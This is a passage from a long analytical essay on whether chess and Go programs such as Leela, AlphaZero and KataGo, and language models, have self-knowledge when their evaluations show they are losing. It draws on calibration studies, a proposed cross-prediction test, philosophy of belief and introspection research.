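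Averages can agree closely even when individual positions differ greatly. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares Leela's evaluation of positions from human games with its evaluation after the move it recommends. On a scale from −1 to 1, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 53.9% of cases without further search, and by more than 0.5 in 3.2%. With 800 search nodes, these shares fell to 12.8% and 0.02%. The comparison uses only the recommended move, so a network that also gives other moves some probability should show small differences, but differences above 0.5 are harder to explain this way.

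The agreement can also fail badly in other programs. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) tests AlphaZero on a game small enough to check every legal position. In many positions, the policy chose a winning move while the value head predicted a loss, so the value estimate would not even be a good forecast of the program's own next move. The value head was especially poor in positions that training had rarely or never reached.

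### Likely mistakes or a shared blind spot

Leela's 21.6% has two possible explanations. The value head may have learned how often this network makes mistakes in such positions and lowered its estimate accordingly. Or the network may fail to recognise the winning move, which would lower both the probability of playing it and the estimate.

Under the second explanation, a program that overlooks a winning move neither plays it nor counts it in its estimate, so a low estimate and a poor result go together even if the network doesn't represent its own mistakes. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela failed to find a forced checkmate after examining 60 million positions. Its highest estimate for any move was a 5.9% chance of winning. It found the checkmate only after the testers had played the first move for it and it had examined another 5.5 million positions. Without that help,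 Leela would have missed the win, so 5.9% may have been a fair forecast of its own result, but it arrived at that number because it hadn't found the checkmate.

Leela's training is evidence against the first explanation, because its value head learned from games played with search, which rarely misses these moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search with its original training settings on the missed puzzles, it preferred the winning move in 99.4% of them, after a median of 861 simulations. On average, the winning move received 93.1% of the simulations.

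These figures roughly indicate what the estimate should be for the player in the training games. If that player chooses the winning move 93.1% of the time and then wins 75.6% of the games, as the value head predicts, that move alone contributes about 70 percentage points to the player's overall chance of winning. The value head's estimate is far lower, at 21.6%. It can't have learned this from the training player usually going wrong here, because that player usually chooses the winning move.

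Sandmann and colleagues think these positions most likely never occurred in training, so the network had to generalise from others. They found that its last layers favour safe moves, which suggests it might generalise from ordinary games, where giving up material for an attack may usually be bad. In 87.3% of these puzzles, however, the winning line includes a sacrifice.

An invented example shows that this kind of generalisation can produce the agreement that the Bellman relation requires, even if the training player never makes a mistake. Suppose the network can't tell 100 positions apart. A sacrifice wins in 20 and loses in the other 80. Search always identifies the 20 correctly, and the player wins 10% of games after a quiet move. From these games, the policy learns to give the sacrifice a probability of 20%. The player wins all 20 games with the sacrifice and 8 of the other 80, so the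 value head learns an estimate of 28%. After the sacrifice, the network can distinguish the positions where it has worked from those where it hasn't.

| Position | Value head | Average over the network's own moves |
|---|---|---|
| the sacrifice wins (20) | 28% | 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 10% = 28% |
| the sacrifice loses (80) | 28% | 0.2 × 0% + 0.8 × 10% = 8% |

The 80 losing positions show that the value head doesn't allow for the network's mistakes. Someone who tested only the 20 winning positions would find perfect agreement and might conclude that it does. Sandmann and colleagues chose positions with a clear winning move, so their comparison resembles the first row. A tester could tell the explanations apart by adding positions in which a similar sacrifice fails. A value head that allowed for the network's mistakes should come close to the average there too.

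Changing how Leela chooses its moves doesn't necessarily change its value head's estimate. Sandmann and colleagues made a variant that takes its move probabilities from the second-to-last layer and leaves the value head unchanged. Without search, this variant found the first move of 43.7% of the missed puzzles, while the ordinary network found none. The variant plays these positions better, but its value head still gives a 21.6% chance of winning because its input and weights are the same.

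Blind spots can also make an estimate too high. In one puzzle from *Diversifying AI* (2023), Black threatens to promote a pawn and White has to find the right move. AlphaZero chose the wrong move, and its value head predicted a win after every legal move in the test. An estimate that reflected the likelihood of a mistake should have been low. A version of AlphaZero that had also trained on puzzles found the right move and evaluated the position correctly. The policy and the value head therefore improved together, as one would expect if both depended on the same understanding of the position, though this is a single puzzle.

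The policy head sometimes fails where the value head does not. Zhou and Riis describe a chess position in which Leela's policy gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move, while its value network estimated a 90.3% chance of winning after the right move. As in the missed puzzles, the network can judge the position after the winning move, and search relies on this to correct the policy. In the 49 missed puzzles that search with the training settings failed to solve, however, the value head usually rated the position after the winning move as lost, so search soon turned to other moves.

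Overall, a shared blind spot explains Leela's figures better than an estimate of its own mistakes does. There is no sign that the network calculates its estimate from its move probabilities.

### KataGo's search-advantage input

Leela's value head has no information about who will play the rest of the game, but KataGo's has an input for this. In *KataGo new run*, Wu, writing as lightvector, explains that in a small share of KataGo's training games, a copy with more search played a copy with less. The copy with more search started at a disadvantage, with either extra stones for the opponent or a komi that favoured the opponent. The new input indicates which side has more search.

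The side with more search wins more often than the position alone would predict, and the network can learn this from its input during training. The effect is larger in more complicated positions. The policy also learns to play more aggressively for the stronger side and more solidly for the weaker one.

Users can set the advantage themselves. According to KataGo's sample settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, the setting runs from −3 to 3, and a negative number makes KataGo play as if it were much weaker than its opponent. The setting's name, "playoutDoublingAdvantage", suggests that each step doubles the amount of search, so 3 would mean eight times as much. KataGo then reports chances of winning that take the difference in strength into account.

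In an invented example, KataGo gives its opponent four extra stones. If the input lists the players as equally strong, KataGo might estimate a 4% chance of winning. If the input lists KataGo as much stronger, it might estimate 25% for the same board. By default, KataGo resigns when its expected result, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), stays below −0.9 for three turns in a row. If draws are impossible, a 4% chance of winning is −0.92 on this scale and 25% is −0.5. If the resignation rule uses the adjusted estimate, and these estimates hold for three turns, KataGo would resign in the first case and play on in the second.

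KataGo's estimate, unlike Leela's, depends on the player's relative strength. But KataGo doesn't measure that strength. In ordinary play it infers from the handicap or the komi that it must be stronger or weaker than its opponent, whether or not this is true. Someone could run KataGo with a single playout per move against a much stronger program and still set the advantage to 3, which would raise its estimate without improving its results.

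The input also covers only one kind of difference, because the weaker side in training used the same network with less search. lightvector points out that this weaker side never plays bad moves on purpose, and guesses that even with little search it is about as strong as a very good amateur. An estimate adjusted for this opponent may be wrong for a beginner, or for a program that misjudges different positions.

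### KataGo's predictions of its own error

KataGo also estimates how far off its evaluation of a position may be. The release notes for KataGo's *New Neural Net Architecture!* list two such estimates, one for the chance of winning and one for the score. *katago-analysis* describes both as short-term uncertainty, which suggests that they concern the next few moves rather than the rest of the game.

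In this invented example, the estimated chance of winning is the same in two positions, but the predicted error isn't:

| Position | Estimated chance of winning | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| quiet endgame | 50% | 2 points |
| large unsettled fight | 50% | 20 points |

Either side might win in both games, but for different reasons. The endgame may be even, as the network estimates, but in the fight one side may already be winning, and the network's estimate doesn't reliably indicate which.

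KataGo's error predictions are closer to a second-order estimate than its search-advantage input, which changes the estimate of who will win. The error predictions are about how reliable that estimate is, but they could still mostly reflect how difficult the position is. Large fights are difficult for almost any program, so a network could learn to predict large errors there without learning anything specific to itself.

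Comparing KataGo with an independently trained Go program could test whether KataGo's predictions are specific to KataGo. If they match its own errors better than they match the other program's errors, they contain information about KataGo itself. The ring-shaped groups that KataGo misjudges would be an especially useful case. If the training measures error by how much KataGo's evaluation changes over the next few moves, a mistake that lasts for a hundred moves would look small, and the predicted error might be low where the estimate is worst.

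### A cross-prediction test

The corresponding test for the chance of winning is whether each program's estimates predict its own results better than a rival's estimates do. The Go player Spight wants a way to measure the accuracy of such estimates, but in *On the accuracy of winrates* he objects that they can't be tested against actual play. He argues that when a program gives White 60%, this doesn't mean White would win about 6,000 of 10,000 games under any known conditions. A tester can get around this by choosing the conditions: which programs play, against whom, and how much they search.

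The test uses two independently trained programs, A and B, and a few hundred positions that neither has trained on. Each program first rates every position, then plays from each one 100 times against the same third program. A and B take the same side in each position. The third program should be about as strong as A and B, so that few positions are always won or always lost. The players must choose some of their moves at random, or the 100 games could all be identical.

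Repeating each position matters because the result of a single game is weak evidence of the expected result. If the true chance of winning is 80%, a single result has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, while the share of wins in 100 games has a standard deviation of 4 points. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* describes the high variance of single results as a problem for training too, and combines results from several variations to reduce it.

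Suppose that A wins 80% of its games from endgame positions and 40% from attacking positions, while B wins 40% and 80%. There are equally many of each, so both programs win 60% overall. The table gives the average squared difference between estimates and expected results in three invented cases:

| Estimates | A's estimates for A's results | B's estimates for A's results | A's estimates for B's results | B's estimates for B's results |
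|---|---|---|---|---|
| each program's fit its own strengths | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| both programs give 60% everywhere | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A gives 60%, B gives 40% or 80% at random | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Each program predicts its own results better than its rival predicts them only in the first case. In the third case, A predicts both programs' results better than B does. A tester who looked only at A's results would mistake A's generally better estimates for knowledge about itself.

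A difference in overall strength can also produce the pattern in the first row. If A wins 70% of its games and B wins 50%, an estimate that always equals a program's own average will predict that program's results better than its rival's estimate does. Such an estimate contains only crude information about the program's strength. To check for more than this, the tester can adjust each set of estimates to match the average results of the player it is supposed to predict, using a separate set of positions. Any remaining advantage must come from differences between positions.

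The amount of computation seems manageable for Go. With 500 positions, the two programs would play 100,000 games. KataGo's main training run in 2019 produced 4.2 million games in 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors. At that rate, the test would take about eleven hours. Full-sized boards and more search would make it slower.

The same program should also play with different amounts of search. A program with 800 playouts will usually get better results than the same program with one, but the network's estimate is identical for both, so it can't be accurate for both. The tester can also test KataGo's search-advantage input by having KataGo play positions with eight times as much search as its opponent, then with an eighth as much, and comparing estimates made with the correct setting, the opposite one, and none. Estimates made with the correct setting should predict the results best, which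 would show that the network uses information about the players' strength when given it.

A program could pass the cross-prediction test because of blind spots alone. If A misses certain winning attacks and B misses certain winning endgames, each will give low estimates in the positions where it does badly. The test therefore needs a final stage that changes how well a program plays without changing how well it evaluates positions. For example, the tester could replace one in five of its moves with a random legal move. Its results would get much worse, but a fixed network that receives only the board would give the same estimates as before. To pass this stage, a program would need information about its own play, such as a record of its recent games, and would have to lower its estimates after repeatedly losing from positions it had rated as won.

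## Deciding between self-knowledge and learned evaluation

If a program lowered its estimates after its own play got worse, it would be using information about itself. Whether it would then know that it was losing depends on what belief and knowledge require. Philosophers have used chess computers to argue about this since at least 1971.

### Predicting a program by its beliefs

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considers how a person might predict a chess computer's moves. The person could trace the electricity through the machine or work through the program's instructions, but the best programs of the time were already too complex for either method. A human opponent can still assume that the computer has certain information and goals, and then work out the most reasonable move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He thinks it is a small step from there to calling the information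 beliefs and the goals desires, and the predictions are the same whichever words one uses.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) later made the stronger claim that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really is a believer. One of his examples is a chess computer that won't take a knight because it knows that doing so would lose a rook.

Dennett needs to stop his account of belief from covering everything, so he discusses the lectern in the room where he is speaking. One could predict that the lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. But everybody already knew that it would stay put, so attributing the belief and desire to it adds no predictive power.

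The same test applies to the claim that a chess program believes it is losing. If the program always picks the move with the highest evaluation, the claim doesn't help predict its next move, because subtracting two pawns from every evaluation leaves the choice unchanged. Saying that the program believes a certain line loses a rook is more useful, because it lets us predict that the program will avoid that line. Saying that it believes it is losing becomes useful only if the program also resigns when its evaluation falls below some threshold, or repeats moves for a draw that it would refuse in a better position. Dennett's standard therefore supports attributing beliefs about moves much more readily than a belief about how the game is going.

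Dennett also allows beliefs that nobody wrote into the program. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes Dennett's story of a programmer who said of a rival's chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board, but the program contained no statement about getting the queen out early.

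Cummins describes how a program could bring its queen out early without being instructed to. It might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move scores well. If its scoring rewards aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it will turn to the queen too soon. Or good opponents might regularly force the queen out. Cummins argues that even if the program did contain such an instruction, executing it wouldn't be believing it, just as a rubber band doesn't believe that it should stretch when someone pulls it. He says a belief requires at least a representation that the system has while it runs, can use as a premise in reasoning, and can check against evidence.

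A falling evaluation meets these conditions better than the early queen does. The program computes the score during the game, revises it through search, and can draw a conclusion from it using a resignation rule. But the learned lessons that produce the score are more like the early queen. A network that lowers its estimate for an exposed king is applying its training, but it has no statement about exposed kings that it could reconsider. Even if its estimates happen to fit its own mistakes, as Leela's did in the missed puzzles, that doesn't mean it has a belief about those mistakes.

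### Searle's Chess Room

The philosopher John Searle denies that any of this is belief. In *I Married a Computer*, a review in The New York Review of Books in April 1999, he attacks a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that discusses Deep Blue. He argues that the computer's symbols stand for chess positions only because programmers use them that way, and that nothing in the machine itself prevents them from standing for dance steps or nothing at all.

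Searle imagines a man who can't play chess, locked in a room. People pass him symbols that describe a chess position, though he doesn't know that. He looks up what to do in a rule book and passes symbols back. If the book is good enough, he wins games without understanding anything about chess. Searle concludes that no computer understands chess just by running a program.

One could extend the story to losing. Following the book's instructions, the man adds up some numbers and, if the total is below −9, hands out a slip that means "I resign". The people outside think he knows he is losing, but he doesn't know there is a game.

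Kurzweil replies in The New York Review of Books that the man is only one component, like a computer's central processor. He argues that the understanding would belong to the whole system of man, book and notes, just as he understands English although none of his neurons do. Searle answers that neither the man nor the whole system has any way of getting from the symbols to what they mean.

Dennett's thermostat example in *True Believers* suggests another reply. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so it is hard to say that its states are about heat. As it is given eyes, a knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, it becomes harder to find another job that it would fit. Dennett sees "no magic moment" in this progression at which real representation begins.

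A game program has few connections to the world, so its states can still be interpreted in more than one way. In noughts and crosses, one can number the squares from 1 to 9 so that every winning line adds up to 15. The same program can then play, unchanged, a game in which players take turns picking numbers and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Nothing in the program determines whether it is about squares or sums. But a lost position in one game is also lost in the other, so "losing" applies under both interpretations, though "corner square" does not. "Losing" would no longer apply to the same positions if the aim of the game changed, as in the give-away checkers that Samuel described.

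Searle thinks his argument also applies to neural networks, because a symbol-manipulating machine can perform any computation that they can. It therefore applies equally to well-calibrated and poorly calibrated programs, and no measurement of accuracy or influence on play could count against it. He also compares computer models of the mind to a simulated stomach, which can't digest a pizza. Estimating seems closer to arithmetic than to digestion, since a machine that simulates adding two numbers does produce their sum. One can accept that a program estimates who is losing without deciding whether it understands the estimate.

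Searle adds that Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers. In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, Dennett grants that Deep Blue's designers did much of its analysis for it, but notes that Kasparov also owed a great deal to other players, coaches and books. An evaluation that came from someone else may therefore still belong to the player or program that now uses it.

### When a number represents losing

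A number inside a network might rise whenever the side to move is losing, yet represent only a missing queen. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss what a representation needs beyond such a correlation. Their example is a pattern that other researchers found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, and reaches its highest values only for that bridge. The pattern also affects what the model writes, since the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the researchers fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum.

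A representation of losing would have to meet similar requirements. It should respond to a lost pawn ending as well as to an exposed king. It should stay low when a player has given up the queen to force checkmate. Changing it should also change the program's play, or at least its evaluation of the position.

It must also be possible for the representation to be wrong. A number that merely goes up when a player's queen is missing is never wrong, because the queen is always missing when it goes up, even if that player is about to win. As Cummins notes, the philosopher Fred Dretske used the word "information" so strictly that a system can't have the information that White is losing unless White is losing. An estimate can be false only if the number has a function that it can fail to perform.

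Ruth Millikan and other philosophers derive a thing's function from its history. A heart's function is to pump because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping, so a diseased heart that can't pump is failing at its function. Beckmann and Queloz report an argument that training can give internal states functions in the same way, because it selects them for what they contribute to the task.

Training selected KataGo's value head for predicting games between copies of KataGo. If two copies would both have overlooked a lost ring, the value head was doing what training had selected it to do when it gave an estimate of 99%, even though the estimate was wrong about the board. The estimate counts as an error only if it has a different function, such as showing users who is ahead. That function comes from the people who built and use the program, as the function of Deep Blue's hand-set evaluation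 always did.

The historical theory makes the causal test more important for move-only models. Training keeps what helps these models predict moves. If a probe found a "losing" pattern that had never affected any prediction, the pattern would have no function, so on this theory it wouldn't represent losing.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) treats understanding as a matter of degree. A system understands a property of something if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing, and supports reliable predictions. Memorised answers don't count. Freeborn argues that neural networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured", made up of many pieces that each work locally, with few general principles connecting them. KataGo's training against the ring attacks fits this well, since the program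 learned to handle some rings without learning how to judge rings in general. Even an unfractured understanding of the board would not be self-knowledge, which has to be about the player.

### Knowing which player one is

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about it. After several circuits, he realised that the sack was his own. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he only stopped to fix his sack when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Perry concluded that no description of a person can replace the word "I" in explaining such actions.

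"White is losing" is like Perry's belief that some shopper is making a mess, before he realises that he is the shopper. An engine's resignation rule relies on a stored record of which colour the engine is playing. This record works like Perry's realisation, but it is a very limited version of "I", because its only effect is to reverse the sign of a number. AlphaZero's network doesn't have even that, because it rates the position for the side to move, whether that is the program or its opponent.

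A language model writes "I", so one can test it more directly. A tester could show it the record of a game it is playing, with the players called Smith and Jones, ask who should offer a draw, and then reveal that the model is Jones. If the model switches from advising Jones to offering a draw itself, it appears to have made the connection that Perry made in the supermarket. But it might only be following a pattern common in text, where a character who learns such a thing acts on it. To rule this out, the discovery that it is Jones would need to have consequences not found in familiar stories.

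### Whether a model predicts itself better than others do

A second standard is privileged access, which means knowing one's own states in a way that nobody else can. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without watching their own behaviour. A resignation rule also uses the score without examining the moves, but anyone who prints the score can do the same. The standard becomes interesting if a system can report something about itself that an outsider with the same external evidence would get wrong.

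In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from examples. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, takes this as a sign that the model has access to information its behaviour doesn't reveal.

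A model could also predict its own choices better than another model does without examining itself. Suppose model A predicts which chess move it would choose in 1,000 positions and is right 600 times, while model B, after training on many of A's moves, predicts A correctly only 520 times. Suppose also that A tends to choose sacrifices and B tends to choose safe moves. If each model names the move it rates highest, A will be good at predicting itself, and B's training may not fully overcome its own tendency toward safe moves.

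Song and colleagues raise this kind of objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). Two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, and this alone could give each an advantage in predicting itself. Song's team therefore used a stricter comparison, between models with nearly identical knowledge. They asked models questions about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models give to the sentences. According to the survey, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

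The same precaution would improve the cross-prediction test for Go programs. Comparing two programs trained separately from the same design, with similar strengths and weaknesses, would be a stricter test than comparing two unrelated programs. If each program still predicted its own results better than the other program predicted them, differences in general style would be less likely to explain the advantage.

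Another experiment concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model picks less probable words. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) had reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) checks whether this requires any inside knowledge by comparing three conditions:

1. A model writes a sentence and says what its own temperature was.
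2. The same model receives the prompt and the finished sentence and infers the temperature.
3. A different model receives the same prompt and sentence and infers the temperature.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models were no better at estimating their own temperature than that of other models, which suggests that they lacked privileged access. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, models tended to report a high temperature whatever the setting was, so their reports seem to have been based on the style of the text. A language model's report that it has been playing badly could similarly be based on the moves, which any reader of the game can see.

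The survey describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that a model predicts its own behavior better than other models can, and attributes this to the model's access to its own learned abstractions. But it does not present these results as evidence that models are aware of how they process anything. It also reports that models did only marginally better than chance when predicting which of two equally suitable rules they would follow.

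Some evidence, however, supports self-knowledge. Language models trained to make risky decisions can describe this tendency when asked, according to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). A model trained to play reckless chess might likewise be able to say that it is reckless, which would be a fact about the player rather than about any position.

Concept injection tests introspection causally. Researchers add the pattern for a concept to a model's hidden state and check whether the model reports it. In chess, they could add a "losing" pattern while the model has a won position. If the model then wrote "I am losing", the pattern would have changed its verdict on the game. The result would be evidence of introspection only if the model reported its own state separately from the board, for example by writing that the position was won but that something was pushing it towards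 the opposite verdict.

### The dolphin's third option

The third standard, monitoring one's own reliability, has a longer experimental history in animals. In *The Uncertain Response in the Bottlenosed Dolphin*, Smith and colleagues (1995) had a dolphin classify tones as high or low, with a third response for declining a trial. The dolphin declined mostly when tones were close to the boundary, where it made the most mistakes, and people given the same task behaved similarly. Smith and colleagues suggested that the dolphin was monitoring its own uncertainty.

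The philosopher Peter Carruthers objected in *Meta-cognition in Animals* (2008) that beliefs and desires of different strengths are enough to explain such results. On his account, the animal needs a belief about the tone but not a belief about that belief.

In an invented example, a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one −1, and declining 0.2. If the animal's belief that the tone is high has a strength of 95%, answering "high" is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so it answers. At 55%, answering is worth 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, so it declines. An observer sees an animal that declines when it is unsure, although the animal only compares three payoffs.

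In later experiments, Smith and colleagues delayed and rearranged the feedback so that monkeys couldn't easily learn which stimuli to avoid. The monkeys still declined difficult trials. This is good evidence against simple conditioning, but it doesn't rule out Carruthers's explanation, since a weak belief about the stimulus is still weak without feedback.

A chess program that repeats moves for a draw when its best alternative scores −1 works as Carruthers describes. It compares a guaranteed 0 with −1 and needs no estimate of how reliable the −1 is. KataGo's prediction of its own error seems to go further, because it is a separate number about the evaluation. Suppose KataGo rated two positions at 50% but searched one of them longer, and the only relevant difference was the predicted error. The evaluation alone couldn't explain the longer search. But Carruthers's explanation can be extended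 to cover this case, since the predicted error may only reflect how difficult the position is.

The same problem arises with language models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found larger models to be well calibrated when judging their own answers. The models may do this by recognising which questions are hard for everyone. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, and compares probes that use that model's hidden states with probes that use another model's. It also cites work in which a predictor trained on the past answers of several models did about as well as probes built for one model.

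Most questions don't help distinguish between the explanations. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 90 of 100 questions. A probe that perfectly predicted the second model's success would also be right about the first model on 90 of them. Only the ten questions on which the models differ can show whether the first model's hidden state contains information specific to that model.

### Four programs and three standards

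| Program | Knows which player it is | Privileged access to its own states | Monitors its own reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written engine | The match software stores its colour | A rule can read the score, but so can anyone else | It may search longer after a sudden drop, by a fixed rule |
| Self-play network such as AlphaZero's | It rates the side to move, whoever that is | No sign of any | It has no output for this |
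| Network that predicts its own error, such as KataGo's | As for AlphaZero | No sign of any | Partly, but the prediction may only reflect difficulty |
| Language model | It uses "I" and can receive its colour in the prompt | Mixed evidence, mostly from outside games | Good calibration in some tests, perhaps from judging difficulty |

The language model has the most entries in favour of self-knowledge, but also the most alternative explanations, because it learned from text by people who have self-knowledge. The game networks are easier to interpret because they had no human descriptions of losing to copy, but they have fewer entries in their favour.

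### Whether it is merely an evaluation

A sceptic can explain nearly everything about the game programs without mentioning a self. Training on results produces a number for the position. One line of software stores the colour the program is playing, and another compares the number with a threshold. KataGo's error prediction is another number about the position, and the blind spots that cause a program's mistakes can also produce estimates that fit those mistakes. Hassabis took much the same view of AlphaGo, explaining that its "thought" was just the output of its value network.

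The best reply is to accept all of this and ask what more a human player has. A club player who sees that she is losing has learned from many games which positions turn out badly. She also knows which colour she is playing and has some idea of how far to trust her judgement. None of these looks like self-knowledge on its own either. If Dennett is right that there is no magic moment, they could together amount to self-knowledge even if each is "merely an evaluation".

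But in the club player, the parts work together. She becomes more pessimistic when she is tired and more optimistic when she learns that her opponent is a beginner. She can also say that a grandmaster would save the position she is about to lose. In AlphaZero and KataGo the parts are separate, and the network receives no record of the program's own results.

Someone could build a program that connects self-knowledge to learned evaluation by recording its results in positions it had rated. It would use this record to correct its estimates for itself but not for other players. Its estimates for itself would then fall after a tester made it play some random moves, as the last stage of the cross-prediction test requires. Searle would still deny that the program understood anything, but the sceptic could no longer explain its estimate without referring to the program as the player.

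AlphaZero, KataGo and Leela don't work like this, and "learned evaluation" describes them better than "self-knowledge". The reply is more promising for language models, because a single network can process the position, the colour it is playing and a record of its past games. Experiments would still have to show that the network uses the record to judge itself, and that it does so better than another model with the same record.
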